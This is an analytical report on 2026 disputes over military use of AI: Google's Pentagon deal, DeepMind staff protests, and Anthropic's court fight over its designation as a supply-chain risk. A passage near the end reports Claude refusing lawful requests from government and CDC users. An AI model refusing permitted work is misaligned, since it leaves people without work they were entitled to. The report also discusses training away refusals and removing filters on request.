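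The lawyer Charlie Bullock told The Information that "should not be used for" only signals that such use is unwelcome, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a human decision between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports both views. The clause on filters also leaves the model's refusals of little use as a limit, because Google must help to remove them on request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

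Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. It seems to distinguish building a particular weapon from selling a general-purpose model, much as its 2018 pledge did. The distinction offers little protection on a classified network, where officers could use the general-purpose model to help select targets and Google might never find out.

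### The staff response in 2026

Hours before Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, because the company could not know how the military would use its models. *Incredibly Ashamed* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people had signed it by early May.

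Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a 25-page proposal, sent to Hassabis, for binding contract terms and an internal review body. The company would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which managers had overruled the body, though the body could not have blocked a contract. Hassabis passed the proposal to policy staff, who, as far as Turner knows, never evaluated it. Meanwhile, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not sign. This is one person's account, and Turner did not take part in the negotiations.

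Turner resigned in June, and the DeepMind researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Google told the BBC that it has a consistent process for reviewing government contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The principles no longer name any prohibited uses, so this gives little indication of what Google would refuse.

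DeepMind staff in London are also trying to form a union. Their demands include restoring the 2018 promise and letting individuals refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Even a recognised union might achieve little on these demands, because British law limits its influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). A right to refuse certain work could perhaps count as a working condition.

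### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

A supplier can still enforce limits on a military customer, as Microsoft did in September 2025. The Guardian and +972 Magazine had reported in August that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that an investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services it sold to an Israeli military unit. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

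Microsoft could do this because it had a written rule, journalists had exposed a breach of it, and the data was in Microsoft's own data centres. Smith said the investigators had relied on the company's business records and had not read the customer's files. The records showed, for example, how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft could then switch off the services remotely. Staff had also protested for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them.

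The step came late and may not have stopped the surveillance, since a customer that one supplier refuses can often find another, as with armed drones. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Meta could not have taken even this step with Llama, because when an army runs the model on its own computers, Meta gets no usage records and has nothing to switch off. It could sue for a breach of the licence only if it found out about the breach.

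Google's classified agreement may leave it in a similar position. Google does not publish Gemini's parameters, but Turner thinks the company installs servers inside the military's isolated network, where it cannot see users' requests. Google could presumably withhold new versions, but President Trump's June order aims to stop suppliers from disabling systems the armed forces depend on.

### Why Google gave up the limit

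Rivals' policies and contracts made Google's rule change easier to defend. OpenAI and Meta had loosened their rules before Google removed its list of prohibited uses, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms for classified work before Google did. But $200 million is less than 0.1 percent of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that Gemini was on GenAI.mil months before ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in August 2026. Google may have wanted much larger government contracts later. No public evidence shows that it changed its rules because a rival had taken a particular contract.

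*Government pressure* explains the 2026 agreement better than the 2025 change. The Trump administration had been in office for only two weeks when Google removed its list, and there is no public sign that it had asked for the removal. By April 2026, Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms by July, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused them. Turner had warned managers that Google was likely to give in because of its government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. Google has not said that it signed under pressure, but the threat was public and recent, so pressure is the best-supported explanation for the 2026 terms.

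*Changed views* about China and the needs of democracies are the explanation closest to the one Google gave. Hassabis signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons but co-wrote the 2025 announcement, which suggests that he had changed his mind or given way to other interests at Google. But according to Turner, he later told staff that the principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the deleted list. The announcement does not mention China or any rival's weapon. A belief that democracies should lead is also no reason to drop a clause that excluded only surveillance in breach of international norms.

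Google's staff had lost leverage, which removed an obstacle to changing the rule but does not explain why managers wanted to change it. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, nearly 5 percent of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time. The 1,000 who signed in 2026 were about half a percent of a workforce of more than 180,000. This comparison overstates the decline in opposition, because many employees did not know about the agreement. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google closed many internal mailing lists after that protest, and that layoffs had made organising harder. The Pentagon still took staff opposition seriously. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven.

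### Whether democracies need unrestricted AI

Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The case for such work is that authoritarian states will use AI in their armies anyway, so a company that refuses to help democracies only weakens them. Hassabis has similarly argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win. This is a good argument against refusing all military work, as the letter's signatories wanted Google to do for classified projects.

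Turner replies that a company can help a democracy without accepting every lawful use. His proposed terms would have allowed missile defence, for example, but not attacks on targets that no person had chosen. He also objects that Google now promises to weigh benefits against harms but has agreed to terms under which it may never learn what its models do. Google can still weigh the benefits and harms of the agreement as a whole, but not those of individual uses it does not know about.

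Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. He thinks that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI reached its own agreement in February, on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, and Google signed two months later.

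## Anthropic's two restrictions and the US Department of War, 2026

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had kept two restrictions on military use of its model Claude. The designation lets the US government keep a supplier's products out of its contracts on security grounds. According to Anthropic, the government had never before applied it to an American company. Two federal courts have since reviewed the decision under different laws and reached opposite results. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do.

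### What Anthropic ruled out, and why

Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that both restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company the July 2025 contract.

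The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve the models, so this restriction could end once the technology and its safeguards were good enough. Better technology would not end the restriction on surveillance, because Amodei considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and more capable AI makes such surveillance easier.

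The restriction on weapons was also narrow, covering only fully autonomous ones. Amodei defined these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets, and he called the partly autonomous drones used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The restriction did not stop the military from using Claude to rank targets in Iran, as long as a person approved the strikes.

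### Lawful surveillance with purchased data

According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in either use Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the law already prohibited everything Anthropic meant by mass surveillance, that restriction would not have ruled out any lawful use.

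Amodei answered that some of it is legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Suppose an agency wants to know who goes to protests in a certain city. It would generally need a warrant to demand months of location records from a phone company. But many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, and the agency can buy the records from a broker as an advertiser would. The records may not include names, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday almost certainly belongs to a particular person, and another purchased list will match the address to a name. Browsing records can then suggest that person's politics, religion and health.

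Until recently, doing this to a whole population took too much work to be practical. If an analyst needed two hours to compile each file, a million files would take two million hours, or a year's work for about a thousand people. A language model can do most of that work, as when Claude helped a single Chinese security office produce thousands of investigations a month. A contract that permits any lawful use would allow the practice until Congress or the courts changed the law.

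The example shows a gap in the law, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon planned to exploit it. The armed forces have additional rules on gathering intelligence about Americans, and a court might still decide that buying data on this scale requires a warrant. Anthropic also worried about accidents, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

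### The objection to a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's main argument was that it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how it uses AI. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Amodei in February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On this view, an unelected company that adds its own rules takes some of the government's power.

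The word "mass" also poses a practical problem because it has no agreed threshold. An officer tracing a foreign agent's contacts might search the records of ten thousand Americans and consider it counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, while the company might consider it mass surveillance. The officer would need to know in advance whether the software would perform the search.

Anthropic made this worry more credible by trying to be flexible. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called them in real time. An exception would have loosened the limit, but a company executive would have had to approve or reject part of an operation already under way. A fixed prohibition that officers know about beforehand interferes less with command. Amodei said publicly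 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

### From negotiations to exclusion

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions at issue. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. In January, Hegseth's memorandum made "any lawful use" a requirement for every AI contract.

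An American operation abroad then added to the distrust. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to another military software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use. The appeals court later described the incident more seriously, as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited that use. Neither restriction obviously covers a raid abroad by American troops.

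On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as both a danger and essential. He publicly refused on the 26th. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two restrictions.

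At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

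Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Michael completed the formal justification, a four-page risk memorandum. The next day Hegseth designated Anthropic under both laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, which had just begun.

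### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The laws look similar, but much of the outcome depended on a few words in their definitions.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause harm** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
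| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The courts had already reached different decisions in the spring. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March, pending a full ruling. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI to the armed forces during a war.

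### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252 because a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on its terms or asking awkward questions. Congress had aimed the law at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in contract talks.

Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. The company delivers a finished model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it, and after that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive with secret changes.

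This second worry has some basis. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to Huamani's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (2026). Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But this is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic.

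Lin examined where the distrust came from and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

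The government argued that it would have acted even without Anthropic's public statements, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it and the government acted only when it refused a contract term. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also thought it made little sense for the government to pursue a contract with a suspected saboteur. In April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model Mythos.

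The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment of Anthropic came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his letters. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before the designation. If it had, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

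Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown which limit he had crossed. Some conservatives welcomed the outcome. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media.

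### The appeals court's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean something like arrange, operate or control. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to decline certain tasks, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

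As evidence that this created a real risk, the court noted that Claude had declined work for government users more than once. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says that the refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Claude had also refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin had given that case little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

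These refusals show that Claude can fail to do lawful work, but they are little evidence about the two restrictions. In the Pentagon's version of Claude, the restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas, however, was concerned about the future. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce such terms through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". A customer who cannot inspect how a supplier trained a model has some reason to worry about this, whatever the supplier's motives.

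Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The judges accepted that he could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of reviewing Claude system by system. They also doubted that the designation had done the company much harm, since its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. They found that Anthropic had been notified promptly enough and had a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

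Katsas and Rao also rejected the retaliation claim. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which is different from advocating AI safety. They noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with the company after it published articles calling for limits. The appeals court took the continuing negotiations as a sign that the Pentagon did not mind the speech, whereas Lin had taken them as a sign that the security fears were not genuine.

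The two rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one before her. The rulings' findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day. But Lin was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to private companies, which went far beyond protecting military systems. It is possible that the Pentagon would have removed Claude over the contract alone, and that the rest was punishment.

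### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" when the court heard arguments in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent she relied on a common rule for reading statutes, that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that the words "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because they follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

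The majority reasonably replied that Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and that the difference presumably means something. But a hostile act can come from any person, so the phrase "any person" does not settle what "manipulate" means.

The ruling could affect many companies outside AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Because it could "deny" the government its product, it might count as a supply-chain risk, as might any company that sends out software updates. If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the law's remaining protections are its requirements that an exclusion be necessary for national security and that no milder measure be reasonably available. The court deferred heavily to Hegseth on both.

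On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, and that the panel had ignored evidence of retaliation. A week later the former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

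On 18 November, the government replied that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. No decision on the request seems to have been made public by early December.

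In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude in their other business, and the appeals court's ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using it.

### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. These exclusions sound like the limits that Anthropic had just lost its contract for defending. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival and the government had just banned his own company.

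As published, OpenAI's limit on weapons was weaker than Anthropic's because it applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so a weapon that chose its own targets could comply with OpenAI's terms and violate Anthropic's.

The difference on surveillance became smaller. After public criticism, OpenAI said within days that the two sides had added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. This wording directly addresses Amodei's main example, but it doesn't clearly cover the accident Anthropic feared, in which a search collects more about Americans than its user intended.

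If the Pentagon could accept this wording from OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic was probably about more than surveillance. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests the sides were not far apart on the text. They may still have been divided by the limit on weapons, the Pentagon's fear of a company veto, or its anger at a supplier that argued in public. The public evidence does not show which mattered most.

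In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies for "lawful operational use". This phrase sets no limit beyond the law, though individual contracts may contain further limits that the public cannot see. Google's April agreement reportedly gave the company no veto over lawful operations.

Even a well-drafted contract may have little effect if the customer can have the model's refusals removed. On 8 September The Intercept published a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" from AI models supplied to the Pentagon. OpenAI denied that it had agreed to the clause. The clause is therefore weak evidence of what any company accepted, but it indicates what the Pentagon wanted.

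A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. How much a low rate would weaken a limit depends on which requests the customer counts. Suppose users send 100,000 requests, 200 of which involve mass surveillance. A model that declined only those 200 would have a refusal rate of 0.2 percent. If the Pentagon measured the rate across all ordinary work, a supplier could achieve a low rate and still keep a narrow limit. If it tested the model only on sensitive requests, the same model would look useless, and the supplier would have to train the refusals away.

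Fewer refusals would help some users, such as an analyst who studies terrorism and needs a model to summarise violent material. But the same training could also remove refusals that protect Americans from unlawful surveillance. OpenAI's claim to keep full discretion over its safety mechanisms is therefore at least as important as the promises in its contract. Rivals' terms preserve some of the substance of Anthropic's limit on surveillance, at least in OpenAI's case, but much less of its limit on weapons. Outsiders cannot check how either limit works on classified networks.

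### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic estimated that the measures against it, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. Lin's order prevented much of this loss, and the company's rising valuation suggests that it could afford to keep its restrictions. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in. In court filings, trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

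Anthropic kept its restrictions even though rivals were ready to replace it and Hegseth had told it so, which is evidence that competition does not always make companies drop voluntary limits. But its refusal did little to limit the armed forces because the Pentagon had other suppliers, as buyers of armed drones did when the United States turned them away. A joint refusal might have had more effect. On the eve of the deadline, more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune (2026). Staff from OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court, but both companies still signed with the Pentagon.

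It is also unclear whether the restrictions ever prevented anything. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not hindered the military's use of Claude. The company could not see that use, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or a journalist. The restrictions depended largely on the Pentagon's willingness to respect a contract. Contracts offer some protection because officials and lawyers generally read them, but Hegseth's statements implied that Anthropic had a much greater power, the ability to switch off a weapon.

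### Elected control and the right to refuse

The Pentagon has a strong but limited democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier with admirable limits could change them, and another might refuse to let its AI help defend an ally it disliked. If the armed forces came to depend on a few models, the companies' views could shape what an elected government could do. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Michael welcomed the appeals court's ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

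That is a good reason for the government to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and Anthropic never disputed the government's right to do so. Amodei offered to help with the transition. A company that declines to sell isn't commanding anybody, and it has no veto while the customer can buy elsewhere. The argument from elected control would be stronger if Anthropic were the only capable supplier, or if it had secretly built a switch into Claude.

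Like elections, a company's freedom to turn down a contract is one of the checks on a democratic government. If a government may respond to a refusal by shutting the company out of unrelated business, fewer companies will refuse, including when officials ask for something illegal. Lin's ruling protects against the broadest form of that punishment, but the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon use a narrower form, which covers every contractor's work for the department.

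Private refusal is a poor substitute for law because it depends on the values and finances of whichever company holds the contract, and a competitor can quickly undo its effect. President Trump's June order is meant to weaken it further. Congress could forbid agencies to buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and it would be made by legislators whom voters can remove.
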